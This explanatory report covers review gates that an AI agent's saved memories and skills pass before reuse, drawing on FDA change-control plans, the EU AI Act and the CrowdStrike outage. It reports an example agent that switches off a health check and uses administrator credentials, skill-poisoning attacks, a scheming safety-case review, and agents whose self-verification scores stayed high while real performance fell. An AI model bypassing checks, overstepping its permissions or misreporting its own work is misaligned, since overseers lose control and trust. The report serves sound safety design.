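# Re-assessment gates before an AI agent's accumulated memories, skills and updates become the default

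## What an AI agent accumulates, and what a gate before promotion decides

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a command line or a browser, to carry out tasks over many steps. The model's weights, the numbers set by training, usually do not change after release. But many agents save notes as they work, such as facts about a project, a user's preferences or procedures that succeeded. The agent reads these notes in later sessions, so its behaviour can change even when the model stays the same. A re-assessment gate is a review or test that such a change must pass before it becomes the default.

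Suppose a company's coding agent has to deploy a new version of a web service on Monday. Two attempts fail. The third works after the agent switches off a slow health check and logs in with an administrator's credentials, and the agent saves the commands in a file as its deployment procedure. On Tuesday, a new session with no access to Monday's conversation finds the file and follows it, as does every later session. No person decided that these later deployments should skip the health check. Reusing the procedure may save hours of work, but it may also let through a fault that the check would have caught.

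In experiments, saved experience has both helped and harmed agents. In *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026), agents that could keep procedures in a persistent directory completed more tasks on all three business platforms in the study. The directory took little upkeep, since agents made one or two calls to look in it and added an entry only when they had something new to record. *Experience Rot* (2026) studies outdated experience. Agents that had done the earlier task themselves then succeeded in only 46% of runs, and they read back the stored result after their first write in only 30% of runs. Agents given a hand-written history that included such a check succeeded in 88% of runs. A gate that tests saved experience on tidy, hand-written examples could therefore miss most of the harm.

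### Memories, skills and the rest of the state

An agent's accumulated state is everything it has saved from earlier work that can affect later sessions. Memories are notes, facts or records that the agent can read later, such as the name of the test server. Skills are procedures, written as text or code, that the agent can follow again, such as Monday's deployment file. The survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) describes the difference as one between what an agent knows and what it can do. The state can also include workflow rules (who must approve what, how often to retry) and, in some research systems, updated weights.

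Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, catalogued coding products as of September 2026 and found that most save memories, skills and project context. They found none that publicly documents lasting weight updates learned from a user's code repository. A person can open, edit and delete the saved files or records, which makes them much easier to gate than a change spread across billions of parameters.

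Saving something and making it the default are separate acts, though some systems do both at once. The game-playing agents in *Is this machine playing?* (2026) have two memory files, and each new session opens with whatever the agent last wrote there. By contrast, each session of prime-agent, a system in *Continual-ARC* (2026), writes to a private store that disappears when the session ends, and only entries explicitly marked as global reach later sessions. In 600 sessions with GPT-6 Luna, none did. A software fault had disabled some of the system's learning functions in those sessions, which may partly explain this. Still, a barrier can block every lesson, including good ones, without testing any of them.

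### The update loop and the place of the gate

In *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) reviewed 683 papers on agents that update their own reusable state and on related subjects. They describe this process as a loop, shown below in slightly simplified form, where *t* counts the rounds.

1. The agent, in state Aₜ, works on a task and leaves a trace τₜ of what it did.
2. Feedback fₜ arrives: a test result, an error message, a correction from the user.
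3. From the trace and the feedback, an update mechanism proposes a set of changes, Δₜ.
4. A selection rule picks one change δ from the set, or none. It draws on an estimate u(δ) of the change's usefulness and on a condition c(δ), which stands for the safety and authorization evidence that the change needs.
5. The state becomes Aₜ₊₁ = U(Aₜ, δ), where the operator U may commit the change, revise it, ignore it or quarantine it.

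Each proposed change in Δₜ is a candidate. The incumbent is the version of the state now in use, Aₜ, and promotion means making a candidate the default for future sessions. The gate comes between steps 3 and 5. Chen and colleagues apply the condition c first, then use u to rank only the candidates that meet it. If the gate instead added c and u into a single score, a sufficiently useful candidate could pass despite a safety objection.

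Zhou and colleagues use a plainer formula, in which the new state is the candidate if the gate accepts it and the old state otherwise. The gate's inputs are validation results, provenance (where the change came from and who authorized it) and the permitted scope of reuse. For Monday's file, a reviewer would check whether the commands work for other deployments, who allowed the use of administrator credentials, and which projects may use the procedure.

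Zhou and colleagues distinguish when an agent observes something, proposes a change, adopts it and reuses it. A gate lengthens the time between proposal and adoption. While the deployment file waits for review, Tuesday's session has to work out the commands again. A strict gate discards useful adaptations, but a lax one lets stale memories and conflicting skills accumulate. Zhou and colleagues suggest setting the strictness by how much later work a mistake could affect, so a fact about one repository can pass on little evidence, while a change to the agent's tools may need integration tests and a way to undo it.

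Other controls act at different points. A memory reset starts the next session with an empty state. According to *SkillBuffBench* (2026), this requires a new session, working directory and memory store, with nothing carried over from one run to the next. A retention limit removes entries by age or number, regardless of their quality. Rollback restores an earlier version after a promoted change proves bad.

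Promoting everything and rolling back mistakes later can't fully replace a gate, because agents build new material from what they save. If an agent summarizes a note and turns the summary into a skill, deleting the note leaves the skill in place. Chen and colleagues cite an attack study, SkillJack, in which 80.0% of the attacks that worked through a skill survived deletion of the records behind it.

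### Why a safety assessment made at release can lapse

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to deploy in a given setting. One type, the inability argument, holds that the system is too weak to cause unacceptable harm in any realistic deployment. As *Safety Cases* (2024) describes it, testers list the ways the system or its users could cause such harm, and devise safer proxy tasks that anyone causing harm in those ways would have to be able to do. They then show that the system fails these tasks even after fine-tuning (further training) on them. A separate premise is that systems will remain incapable "even as they learn or are modified during the deployment window". The paper gives the example of a system that cannot help make a biological weapon at release, but then trains on hundreds of conversations with biology professors and infers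 steps it had been missing.

Saved skills can also make a release test outdated, even without further training. The test covered the model with the state it had at the time. A year later, the same model may be working from hundreds of stored procedures, some of them for tasks it used to fail. The test result may then no longer describe the agent in use, though it is still true of the agent that was tested.

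This gap has appeared in a published safety case. Google DeepMind had argued that its 2025 model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), six reviewers could not establish whether the argument covered the language model alone or also its long-term memory and tools. They drew up their own model of the deployed system, with eleven components, including a memory store, and concluded that the evaluations had tested only the language model at the core. This matters because the argument relied partly on the model's limited awareness of its own situation, and memory and retrieved documents can supply that awareness during use.

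Google DeepMind had extended its conclusion to immediate successors within four months. The reviewers wanted explicit conditions under which the safety case stops holding, and triggers for a new evaluation. Their sample triggers include model updates, wider deployment and jumps in capability that continuous testing detects. Growth of the agent's memory is not on the list, so it would trigger a new evaluation only if someone were already testing often enough to notice its effects. The reviewers had little contact with the company, and some of the detail they found missing may exist in internal documents. But the difficulty is general. According to *Accountable partial understanding* (2026), traditional assurance cases assume a fairly stable product, stable evidence and a change process that people manage, and autonomous AI systems unsettle all three assumptions.

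How worrying this is in practice depends largely on how far the model is from being able to do a dangerous task. If it fails even much easier versions of the task, a folder of deployment notes is unlikely to make it succeed, and *Safety Cases* recommends demonstrating such a margin. Fine-tuning on the proxy tasks probably also improves performance more than most saved notes would, so a thorough release test already allows for some later improvement. But that allowance shrinks as models approach the threshold, and fine-tuning can miss strategies that were absent from the training examples. Memories can also affect more than capability, and in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), memories from harmless tasks alone were enough to make agents less safe.

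### Evidence of usefulness and permission to reuse

Monday's successful deployment is some evidence that the procedure is useful, but it does not justify letting every later session log in as an administrator. Chen and colleagues build much of their framework on this distinction, which is why u and c are separate terms in the loop.

Their best example is the sentence "for this user, choose the fastest option even if it costs more." On a web page, it is a stranger's claim. In long-term memory it becomes a preference, in a workflow rule it can steer many later tasks, and as a template for tool calls it can lead the agent to spend money. Because the same words can have such different effects, a gate needs to account for where an item is saved. The benchmark in *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) records this, sorting a user's claims by whether they disappear when the session ends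 or are saved in a user profile, a general memory or a reusable skill.

Chen and colleagues call a promotion safe only under four conditions. A person or system with the authority to approve the item's new role must have done so. The item's original safety limits must still hold in the new setting. The selection process must not have discarded evidence against the change, which for Monday's file would include the disabled health check. Anything later derived from the item must remain traceable to it. The survey bases these requirements on known failures and does not report a gate that meets all four and works from end to end.

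Zhou and colleagues add that even the evidence of usefulness is weaker than it looks. A passing test supports the software the agent has just produced, but only later tasks can show whether the lesson drawn from that work will help with the next piece.

Chen and colleagues propose three metrics for promotion, none of which is an established standard yet. The safe promotion rate is the share of promotions that meet the conditions. It is undefined for an agent that promotes nothing, so an agent cannot get a perfect score by refusing to learn. Boundary drift is the distance between the agent's current and initial decisions on a fixed set of safety probes. Negative-evidence coverage is the share of observed refusals, failures, corrections and near misses that the selection step kept or consulted.

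### Five choices in the design of a gate

Gates in medicine, software and agent research look very different, but their designers must all decide the same five things: what the gate tests, what it compares the results against, who gives the verdict, which verdicts are possible, and what happens after a rejection.

Testing a change alone is quick, since a reviewer can read Monday's file in a minute and spot the administrator login. But a change's effect depends on the agent that receives it. *REM* (2026) gave the same experience memory to five coding models. The three weaker ones gained between 1.0 and 4.1 percentage points in resolved tasks from a document of past experience, while the two strongest lost between 2.0 and 9.1 points under every form of the memory; Opus 4.8 fell from 47.5% to 39.4%. Most results come from a single run per model, so the direction of these effects is more reliable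 than their size. Safety can also depend on how a change combines with what the agent already has. Chen and colleagues describe attacks that spread a harmful workflow over three skills, each plausible by itself. When the checking program ChainGuard was also given the skills already installed, the attacks' success rate dropped from 69.0% to 22.5%, with almost no effect on harmless workflows. Both results favour testing the whole resulting agent, although this is slower and must be repeated for each candidate.

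Evaluators usually compare a candidate with the incumbent by running the same tasks with and without the candidate. They can also compare it with the agent as first released, an agent with no saved state, or a fixed standard. With any of these baselines, an average can be misleading. If a candidate solves nine tasks in a hundred that the incumbent failed but fails six that the incumbent solved, the average rises by three points despite six regressions, or losses caused by the change. Zhou and colleagues therefore want gains and regressions counted separately, on a held-out test whose tasks played no part in producing the candidate. Chen and colleagues would run safety probes in the same paired way, to catch a candidate that maintains performance but weakens refusals or drops a required confirmation.

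The decision may rest with an automatic check, the user, an organization's policy or some mixture of these. The agent itself is the most convenient judge, but a poor one. Zhou and colleagues cite experiments in which agents' own verification scores stayed almost perfect while their performance on sealed tests remained low or got worse. Results improved across six models when an external audit decided what to accept or reject.

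Besides accepting or rejecting a candidate, a gate can narrow it, for instance by admitting the deployment procedure for one test server only, or send it back for revision. It can also quarantine a doubtful candidate, keeping it in storage but out of normal use until more evidence comes in. These options save useful material that rejection would discard, but someone has to review the quarantined items, or they will go unused just as if they had been rejected.

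Chen and colleagues propose that the gate record each candidate it considers and the evidence for accepting or rejecting it. If the system deletes a rejected candidate instead, the agent may hit the same slow health check next week and propose the same shortcut, and with enough attempts a noisy test will eventually let it through. With a record, a later reviewer can see that the deployment file has been proposed three times before and why it failed each time.

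## Medical devices: changes approved in advance under the FDA's plans

Products that change after approval were a problem for medical device regulators before they were one for developers of AI agents. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many devices before companies may sell them, including software that reads X-rays or monitors heart rhythms. The AI software it authorized typically had a "locked" algorithm, which stays the same until the manufacturer releases a new version. An algorithm that keeps learning could diverge from the version the FDA reviewed. *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* describes this concern as one of the particular difficulties of regulating AI.

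Manufacturers could improve even a locked algorithm only slowly. Devices reach the US market mainly by three routes: premarket approval (PMA) for the riskiest devices, a 510(k) notification for devices substantially equivalent to one already on sale, and De Novo classification for new types of lower-risk device. After a 510(k) clearance, a manufacturer needs a new submission for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. For a PMA device, it needs one for most changes that affect safety or effectiveness at all. A company that wanted to retrain its software every quarter might have needed four submissions a year.

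### From the 2019 proposal to the current guidance

In April 2019 the FDA published a discussion paper that proposed reviewing some changes in advance. The manufacturer would submit "pre-specifications", which list the changes it expects to make, and an "algorithm change protocol", which sets out how it will make and check them. The FDA calls the combined document a predetermined change control plan, or PCCP. A change in the device's intended use would still restart the approval process, according to *Global Regulatory Frameworks for the Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*.

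Congress gave these plans a legal basis in December 2022, when it added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Before that, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the FDA had generally required follow-on submissions for changes made after a device reached the market. Under section 515C, a change that is consistent with an authorized plan does not need a PMA supplement or a new 510(k).

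The FDA followed with draft guidance in April 2023 and issued the final text, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (FDA, 2024), on December 4, 2024. The current version (FDA, 2025), issued under the same title in August 2025, keeps the same three-part plan. The December text was already final, though some summaries, such as Yoo's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025), treat it as a preliminary step. The guidance is not binding, so a manufacturer may propose another approach that satisfies the law. Once the FDA has authorized a plan, however, the manufacturer can't freely depart from it.

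### The three parts of a plan

A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) opens with a description of modifications, which lists each planned change, the reason for it and the performance the changed device should reach. The FDA recommends that a plan include only a limited number of changes, each specific enough to test. Retraining on more data of the same kind and adding support for another make of scanner usually qualify. A plan can also cover adapting the device to a subgroup of its original patient population once the manufacturer has enough data on that subgroup.

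The second part, the modification protocol, sets out how the manufacturer will make, test and release each change. It has four components:

- Data management covers the collection of new data and the separation of training data from test data. Developers should have no access to the test data, which should generally come from different hospitals or clinics. If the manufacturer plans to use the same test data repeatedly, the FDA asks how it will keep developers from learning too much about them.
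- Retraining practices identify which parts of the software may change and what triggers retraining, such as a certain amount of new data or a drift in the patients' data.
- Performance evaluation fixes the measures, statistical tests and acceptance criteria in advance. The manufacturer compares the new version with both the original device and the last modified version, since comparing it only with the last one could let small losses add up.
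- Update procedures explain how the change will reach devices, what users will learn about it and how the manufacturer will monitor the results. The FDA also asks whether there are criteria for rolling an update back.

The third part, the impact assessment, evaluates the benefits and risks of each change, including the risk of unintended bias. It compares the unmodified device with versions that each include a single change, then describes how the changes affect one another and their combined effect. It also explains how the tests in the protocol will control the risks.

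The FDA decides whether the plan is good enough, and the manufacturer then decides whether each update meets it. The manufacturer keeps the test evidence on file but does not wait for the agency's approval. If the manufacturer later makes a submission for another change, the FDA wants a summary of the updates already made under the plan, but does not intend to review their adequacy again. A weak acceptance criterion that passes the first review could therefore affect every later update.

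The law provides one safeguard against a baseline that shifts with each update. A company seeking 510(k) clearance must compare its device with an existing one. If the existing device has a PCCP, the company must use the version from before any changes under the plan. An updated version can be used for comparison only after the FDA has cleared it in a later submission.

### What falls outside a plan

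Every change in a PCCP must keep the device within its intended use and, generally, within its indications for use, meaning the conditions and patients the device is for. The FDA considers most changes to the indications too hard to assess in advance, but it allows a few exceptions, such as specifying use with an additional component. The law firm Ropes & Gray regards these exceptions as a slight softening of the 2023 draft. Revising the plan generally requires a new submission.

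The FDA's hypothetical examples show where it draws the line:

| Software | Change the plan covers | Change that needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Skin-lesion analysis | Running on two more smartphones whose cameras meet the plan's specifications | Using a thermographic camera, or giving the software directly to patients |
| Feeding-tube checks on chest X-rays | Detecting more misplaced tubes, and supporting more X-ray machines | Detecting a collapsed lung as well |
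| Ventilator settings | Retraining for patients with a particular condition | The same retraining, tested against a different reference standard from the one in the plan |
| Shoulder ultrasound | Detecting abnormalities more accurately | Claiming better performance in a subgroup of children |

The ventilator case is the strictest of these. The manufacturer had planned the change and retrained the software on new data, but it could not follow the agreed test method, which was enough for the FDA to require a new submission.

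A plan may include automatic updates, even for a device that learns continuously. The FDA treats these as more complex and suggests that manufacturers limit what an automatic update may change. It does not prescribe the limits, and advises manufacturers to discuss them with the agency before submitting. A plan may also include site-specific updates, but it must state which local conditions justify a different version, and the labeling should describe the version in use at each site. In the FDA's ventilator example, the manufacturer checks the retrained model against patient outcomes and adverse events, then installs it only at the sites it suits.

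If an update misses its acceptance criteria, the manufacturer must record the failure and leave the update out. *Small Change* (Baumhardt, 2025) points out that the final guidance blocks only an "unresolvable failure", so the manufacturer may test again if an investigation traces the problem to a cause unrelated to the plan. Retesting is reasonable after a fault in the test equipment, for example, but the manufacturer runs the investigation and may find outside causes more readily than faults in its own product. An inspector can use the record to check the manufacturer's conclusion. Significant changes outside the plan generally make the device "adulterated and misbranded" in law, and the FDA can seek seizure or an injunction.

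The labeling should inform users that the device uses machine learning, that it has an authorized PCCP, and that updates may alter its performance, inputs or use. After an update, the labeling should describe what changed, how the manufacturer made the change, the supporting data and the device's current performance. It should omit planned changes that haven't been made, because readers might think the device already has them. The public summary of the authorization should describe those changes and the tests they must pass. The guidance does not specify whether users may decline an update, but the FDA asks manufacturers to consider the question.

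### A patient monitor before and after retraining

One of the FDA's examples is intensive-care software that analyses heart signals, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer wants to retrain it to reduce false alarms. Under the plan, the retrained version must significantly lower the false-alarm rate, and its sensitivity (the share of unstable episodes it detects) must not fall below the original device's by more than a set amount, called the non-inferiority margin.

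The FDA leaves the figures blank, but invented ones show how the rule works. Suppose the original device detects 90% of episodes and the margin is 3 percentage points, so the updated device must detect at least 87%. In a test on 1,000 episodes, it detects 89%. The update passes because the 95% confidence interval, which allows for chance in the choice of episodes, starts at about 87.1%. With the same result on only 200 episodes, the interval would start at 84.7%, and the update would fail. Both calculations treat the original 90% as exact. The burden of proof is on the manufacturer, so it can't get a worse device through simply by running a test too small to detect the loss.

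In the first scenario, the retrained software meets both criteria. The manufacturer updates the labeling, informs users, documents the change and releases it without a new submission.

In the second scenario, retraining leaves sensitivity and false alarms unchanged, but the manufacturer notices that the software can now predict instability before it begins. The company wants to advertise this ability but needs a new submission, because the plan contains no method for testing predictions. The original measures can't show whether the predictions are safe to rely on, and a nurse might respond very differently to a warning about the next hour than to an alarm about the present.

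Manufacturers have also used such plans. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung disease, idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis. The update had to meet the original version's targets for overall sensitivity and specificity (the share of people without the disease whom it correctly identifies). The developers separated training and test data so that no patient appeared in both. They also compared the two versions on subgroups of patients to check that the update was not unacceptably worse for any of them. The plan still used the 2019 terms "pre-specifications" and "algorithm change protocol".

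### How many devices have a plan

Few manufacturers have used this option. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) examined 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorized from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 of them (5.4%) had a PCCP, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026).

*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports a higher share for 2024 alone, 28 of 168 devices (16.7%). Much of the gap may come from how the researchers chose their devices, since 794 devices over three years is about 265 a year, well above 168. Fifteen of the 28 plans were for radiology devices. On either count, manufacturers of most AI devices still have no authorized way to make significant changes without another submission.

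Dabek and colleagues also checked which parts of each plan were public. A list of modifications was available for 90% of the plans, a modification protocol for 83%, a way of notifying users for 74% and an impact assessment for 72%. All four were available for 72%. Among plans that explained how users would hear of changes, 70% relied on labeling or instructions for use, 33% on notices in the software and 30% on direct correspondence. These figures measure only disclosure. A plan can include a poor impact assessment, or a thorough one that the public summary omits, and the figures don't show whether updates under the plans made devices better or worse.

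Dabek and colleagues call the low take-up a possible "missed opportunity" and say its causes are still unknown. Ropes & Gray suggest some: a plan takes substantial work before the device is on sale, it is unclear how many and which types of changes the FDA will accept, and its advice to individual companies may be inconsistent. Manufacturers that rarely change their software also have little reason to write a plan.

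### The European exemption for planned changes

The European Union's AI Act contains a similar exemption. Providers of high-risk AI systems must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements, and repeat it after any "substantial modification". According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, Article 43(4) exempts changes to systems that continue to learn after release if the provider determined those changes at the initial assessment and included them in the technical documentation. The European Commission's *Recital 128* adds that the initial assessment must have covered the changes. A change in the system's intended purpose still requires a new assessment.

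*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act does not specify how detailed the advance description must be, and treats the FDA's PCCP as the most developed model. The Act also relies less on outside review. For most kinds of stand-alone high-risk system, including those for employment and education, the provider does its own conformity assessment, so it can write the plan and then judge both the plan and each later update.

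The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main duties for high-risk systems, which are in Sections 1 to 3 of the AI Act's third chapter. The postponement does not cover Article 43, which is in Section 5 and has applied since August 2, 2026, the general date in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*. But the requirements that an assessment would check apply only from December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems, and from August 2, 2028 for those in regulated products. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* lists medical devices among these products. The exemption will therefore matter little before those dates. Its wording may also have changed, because the Omnibus amended Article 43 and the Commission's online text does not yet show the amendments.

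High-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin get a grace period, but it ends if the provider significantly changes their design, so an update can bring an older system under the full rules. An ordinary coding agent would probably not count as high-risk, though the Act has separate duties for general-purpose models.

### An illustrative plan for a coding agent's skill library

The following illustrative plan, with invented figures, adapts the PCCP's three parts to a company's coding agent. The agent's intended use is to maintain and deploy the company's existing web services with an ordinary developer's permissions.

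1. Description of modifications
   - Type A: adapt an existing skill to a new version of a tool the agent already uses. Promotion is automatic if the tests pass.
   - Type B: add or revise a skill for a task the agent already performs, to save time or reduce failures. The owner of the affected service must also approve it.
   - Type C: add a skill for one code repository, which only sessions in that repository can load. Promotion is automatic, and the repository's owner receives a notice.
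   - Outside the plan: new tools, credentials or network access, new kinds of task, any skill that skips or weakens a check, and changes to the plan or its tests.
2. Modification protocol
   - Data: the company keeps 500 held-out tasks that neither the agent nor the people writing skills can read, and replaces 100 of them each quarter. For Type C it also withholds 50 tasks from the repository concerned.
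   - Drafting: the agent may propose a skill after three successes at the same task, or when a tool's version changes. Each candidate links to the sessions that produced it.
   - Performance: once a week, the company runs the whole agent on the held-out tasks with the new batch of skills, with the incumbent library and with the original library. Allowing for chance, the new success rate must be no more than 3 percentage points below either comparator. In 100 safety probes, the agent must keep every confirmation and check that it performed with the original library.
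   - Failure: the company records the result and quarantines the batch. It tests the same batch again only if an engineer outside the team finds a fault in the test.
   - Update: each library has a version number and a note of what changed. If failed deployments rise by a fifth within two weeks, the company restores the previous version and removes anything the agent derived from the new skills.
3. Impact assessment
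   - Before the plan takes effect, the security team assesses each type of change alone, then identifies skills that share tools or call one another. It also estimates the combined effect of a year of promotions.

Monday's deployment file would fail before any test because it skips the health check and uses an administrator's credentials. The agent could propose a revised procedure that waits longer for the health check and logs in with an ordinary account. That would be a Type B change and could go on to testing.

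Each weekly batch requires 1,500 runs to test three libraries on 500 tasks, and the safety probes add more. With fewer tasks, the 3-point margin would be hard to meet. Suppose the new and incumbent libraries lead to different outcomes on a tenth of the tasks because agents vary from one run to the next. Even if both libraries solve the same number of tasks, a one-sided 95% confidence bound would put the new library's possible loss at about 2.3 points. The new library would therefore pass with a 3-point margin but fail with a 2-point one.

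### Fixed purposes and open-ended skills

The medical model works best for Type A changes. Adapting a skill to a new version of a command-line tool is much like supporting another smartphone, because the purpose stays the same, the company can foresee the change, and a test can show whether the old task still works. Settling the acceptance criteria before anyone has seen the candidate also helps, because the team then can't relax them to accept a shortcut that would save a day's work.

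The analogy weakens when the agent learns something new. The patient monitor has one purpose, and its manufacturer can count missed episodes and false alarms against a clinical reference standard. A general agent may do work as different as writing reports and repairing databases, and its most valuable new skill may be for a task that nobody listed in the plan. Under a plan limited to listed tasks, that skill would need separate review, as the FDA requires for the monitor's predictions. Separate review is a modest burden for a device that changes once a year, but it could become the usual route for an agent that proposes new skills every day. If the company instead wrote a broad description, such as "any skill that improves productivity", it would have no specific endpoint to test.

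The plan could specify what a skill may affect instead of what it teaches. The illustrative plan does this in part by barring new credentials and network access, and the FDA's suggestion of limits on automatic updates is consistent with this approach. Checking that a skill stays within such limits is easier than judging the value of an unfamiliar skill. But a developer's ordinary permissions may be enough to delete a customer's data, and several permitted skills could together enable a task outside the agent's intended use. Held-out tasks drawn from the agent's earlier work would probably not reveal such problems.

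Combinations are also a much larger problem for a skill library than for a device. A PCCP with three planned changes has three pairs to consider, while a library of 200 skills has 19,900. Testing the whole library avoids checking every pair, but it covers only the combinations that arise in the test tasks. Type C skills also leave each repository with a slightly different agent. The FDA can ask a manufacturer to justify a special version for a few hospitals, but a company with thousands of repositories could hardly justify a separate version for each one.

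The underlying model may also change. A device manufacturer normally controls the model it retrains, but a company using a coding agent may receive a new model from its supplier while its skill files stay the same. *REM* found that the same memory helped weaker models and harmed stronger ones, so earlier approvals of skills may not hold for the new model. A plan for a skill library would need to require retesting the existing skills whenever the model changes, even if no one has proposed a new skill.

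Finally, a device manufacturer has to persuade the FDA that its plan is adequate, and faces legal penalties for departing from the plan. A company with a coding agent would usually write, approve and apply its own plan, and could loosen the criteria after a useful skill failed them. A separate team or an outside auditor could fill some of the FDA's role by controlling the plan and the held-out tasks, without having to review every skill.

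## Software releases: staged rollout, approval boards and the CrowdStrike failure

Most software companies decide for themselves whether an update is good enough, as a company with a coding agent would. They also change their products much more often than device manufacturers do. King's *Major tech changes more likely to cause incidents* reports that the financial firms reviewed by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) each made an average of 35,000 changes to their live systems in 2019, or almost a hundred a day. At that rate nobody can study every change at length, so companies rely heavily on automated tests and on releasing a change to a few users first.

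### From a code change to every user

Practice varies between companies, but a change to a web service typically goes through these steps:

1. Version control: a developer saves the change in a system that records every version of the code and who wrote it. A colleague often reviews it here.
2. Automated tests: a build system turns the code into a working program and tests it. Unit tests check single functions, and integration tests check that the parts work together.
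3. Staging: the team runs the new version on a copy of the live system, without real users.
4. Canary release: the team sends a small share of real traffic, perhaps 5%, to the new version. The rest stays on the old one.
5. Comparison: monitoring software compares errors and response times in the two groups over the same period.
6. Wider rollout: if the new version does no worse, the team increases its share in stages, for example to 25%, then 50%, then 100%.
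7. Rollback: if the new version does worse at any stage, the team returns all traffic to the old one.

The new version is the candidate and the old version is the incumbent. Tests and staging are a gate the candidate must pass before it reaches any user. A canary release then promotes it for a few users, and the results determine whether it is promoted further. The health check that the coding agent switched off on Monday is usually part of this process, since it can stop a rollout when the new version fails to respond properly.

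Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of its guidance on running large online services, explains that some defects will reach users despite testing, because test environments differ from the live system and tests probably don't cover every situation. In Google's experience, new programs or new configuration trigger most incidents. The navigation company Waze estimates that canary releases can prevent a quarter of the incidents on its services, according to Davidovich and Chamley's *Canary analysis*.

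### What a small canary can miss

In an example from Google, a new version of a service fails 20% of the requests it handles. If the team releases it to everyone, a fifth of all requests fail until someone fixes it. If the team first sends the new version only 5% of requests, known as a 5% canary, 1% of all requests fail. Monitoring of the whole service might not distinguish that 1% from ordinary errors, so the team has to measure each version separately. It then sees a 20% failure rate in the new version and almost no failures in the old one.

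Rare faults are much harder to find. Suppose a fault makes one request in 10,000 fail, and the service receives a million requests a day. A canary with 1% of the traffic handles about 417 requests in an hour. The chance that none of them fails is 0.9999⁴¹⁷, or about 96%, so the faulty version will probably pass. After full rollout it will cause about 100 failures a day. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, the canary must handle about 30,000 requests, which takes three days at 1% of traffic or 14 hours at 5%. Even then, one failure is weak evidence of a new fault if the current version also fails occasionally.

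A longer canary helps, but a company that releases 20 changes a day can't watch each one for three days. Google strongly advises running only one canary at a time, because overlapping canaries can make each other's results harder to interpret. A canary run on a quiet night will miss faults that appear only under heavy load. Google suggests choosing perhaps a dozen measures at most, starting with those that best reflect problems for users. Too many measures make false alarms common, and operators may start to ignore the canary.

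The two groups also need to run at the same time. If the team replaces the old version on Friday and compares the weekend with the working week before it, a change in users' habits may look like a fault in the software. Groups running at the same time can still affect each other through a shared database. If a bad canary slows down both versions equally, the comparison will show no difference, so Google recommends using fixed standards as well.

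### How one file crashed 8.5 million computers

The cybersecurity company CrowdStrike used staged rollout for its program code in July 2024, but not for the detection rules that the code reads. Its Falcon sensor monitors a computer for signs of an attack. On Windows, part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole machine.

According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company tested each new version of the sensor, then released it to its own staff, then to early adopters and finally to all customers, who could choose to stay one or two versions behind. CrowdStrike released detection rules, which it describes as "configuration data" rather than code, more quickly so that the sensor could respond to new attacks. An automatic checker, the Content Validator, examined each rule, and CrowdStrike then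 released it without a staged rollout.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to a sensor version released that February, which introduced a new type of rule for attacks that abuse the channels through which Windows programs communicate. The rule type's definition listed 21 input fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values. Tests missed the mismatch because the test rules had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never had to read the missing value. The rule type also passed a stress test on March 5, and the four rules of this type that CrowdStrike released in March and April worked normally because they didn't use the 21st field either.

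On July 19 the company released two more rules, one of which required a specific value in the 21st field. The validator approved it because it compared the rule with the definition, which had 21 fields, and not with the 20 values the sensor supplied. The update went out at 04:09 UTC. On each machine that received it, the next relevant message from Windows made the sensor try to read a 21st value. The sensor read memory beyond the end of the 20-value list, and Windows crashed.

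CrowdStrike withdrew the update at 05:27, 78 minutes after releasing it. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that it affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of the total, but many belonged to organizations that run critical services, including airlines. The withdrawal protected computers that had not yet received the update but did not repair the ones that had crashed. According to GeekWire's *CrowdStrike outage hits 8.5M Windows devices*, the fix was to start each machine in safe mode and delete the update file. About 99% of sensors were back online by July 29, ten days after the release.

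A canary release to a few hundred Windows machines would almost certainly have caught this fault, because it crashed computers almost as soon as they received the file, unlike a fault that affects one request in 10,000. CrowdStrike had relied on the March stress test, the validator and the earlier successful rules, but none of these had tested a specific value in the 21st field.

The company made changes at several points:

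| Weakness | Change |
|---|---|
| Nothing compared the number of fields in the definition with the number of values the sensor supplied | The build tools make this comparison, from July 27, and the sensor supplies all 21 values |
| The sensor could read beyond the end of its list | A check added on July 25 prevents this |
| Tests used only a wildcard in the 21st field | Automated tests use a specific value in every field of every rule type |
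| The validator checked rules only against the definition | New checks, due by August 19, reject rules that use more fields than the sensor supplies |
| CrowdStrike stress-tested the rule type, but not each new rule | It tests every new rule before release |
| New rules had no staged rollout | Each rule goes to a canary group, then to successively larger groups, with time to collect data between stages |

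CrowdStrike also gave customers more control over when and where they receive new rules, and hired two outside security firms to review its code. Staged rollout leaves the last customers to receive a rule exposed to a new attack for longer. But the fast route handled urgent and routine rules the same way. The July update was a routine one, meant to gather data on possible new attack techniques, and could probably have waited a few hours.

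### Memories are data that change behaviour

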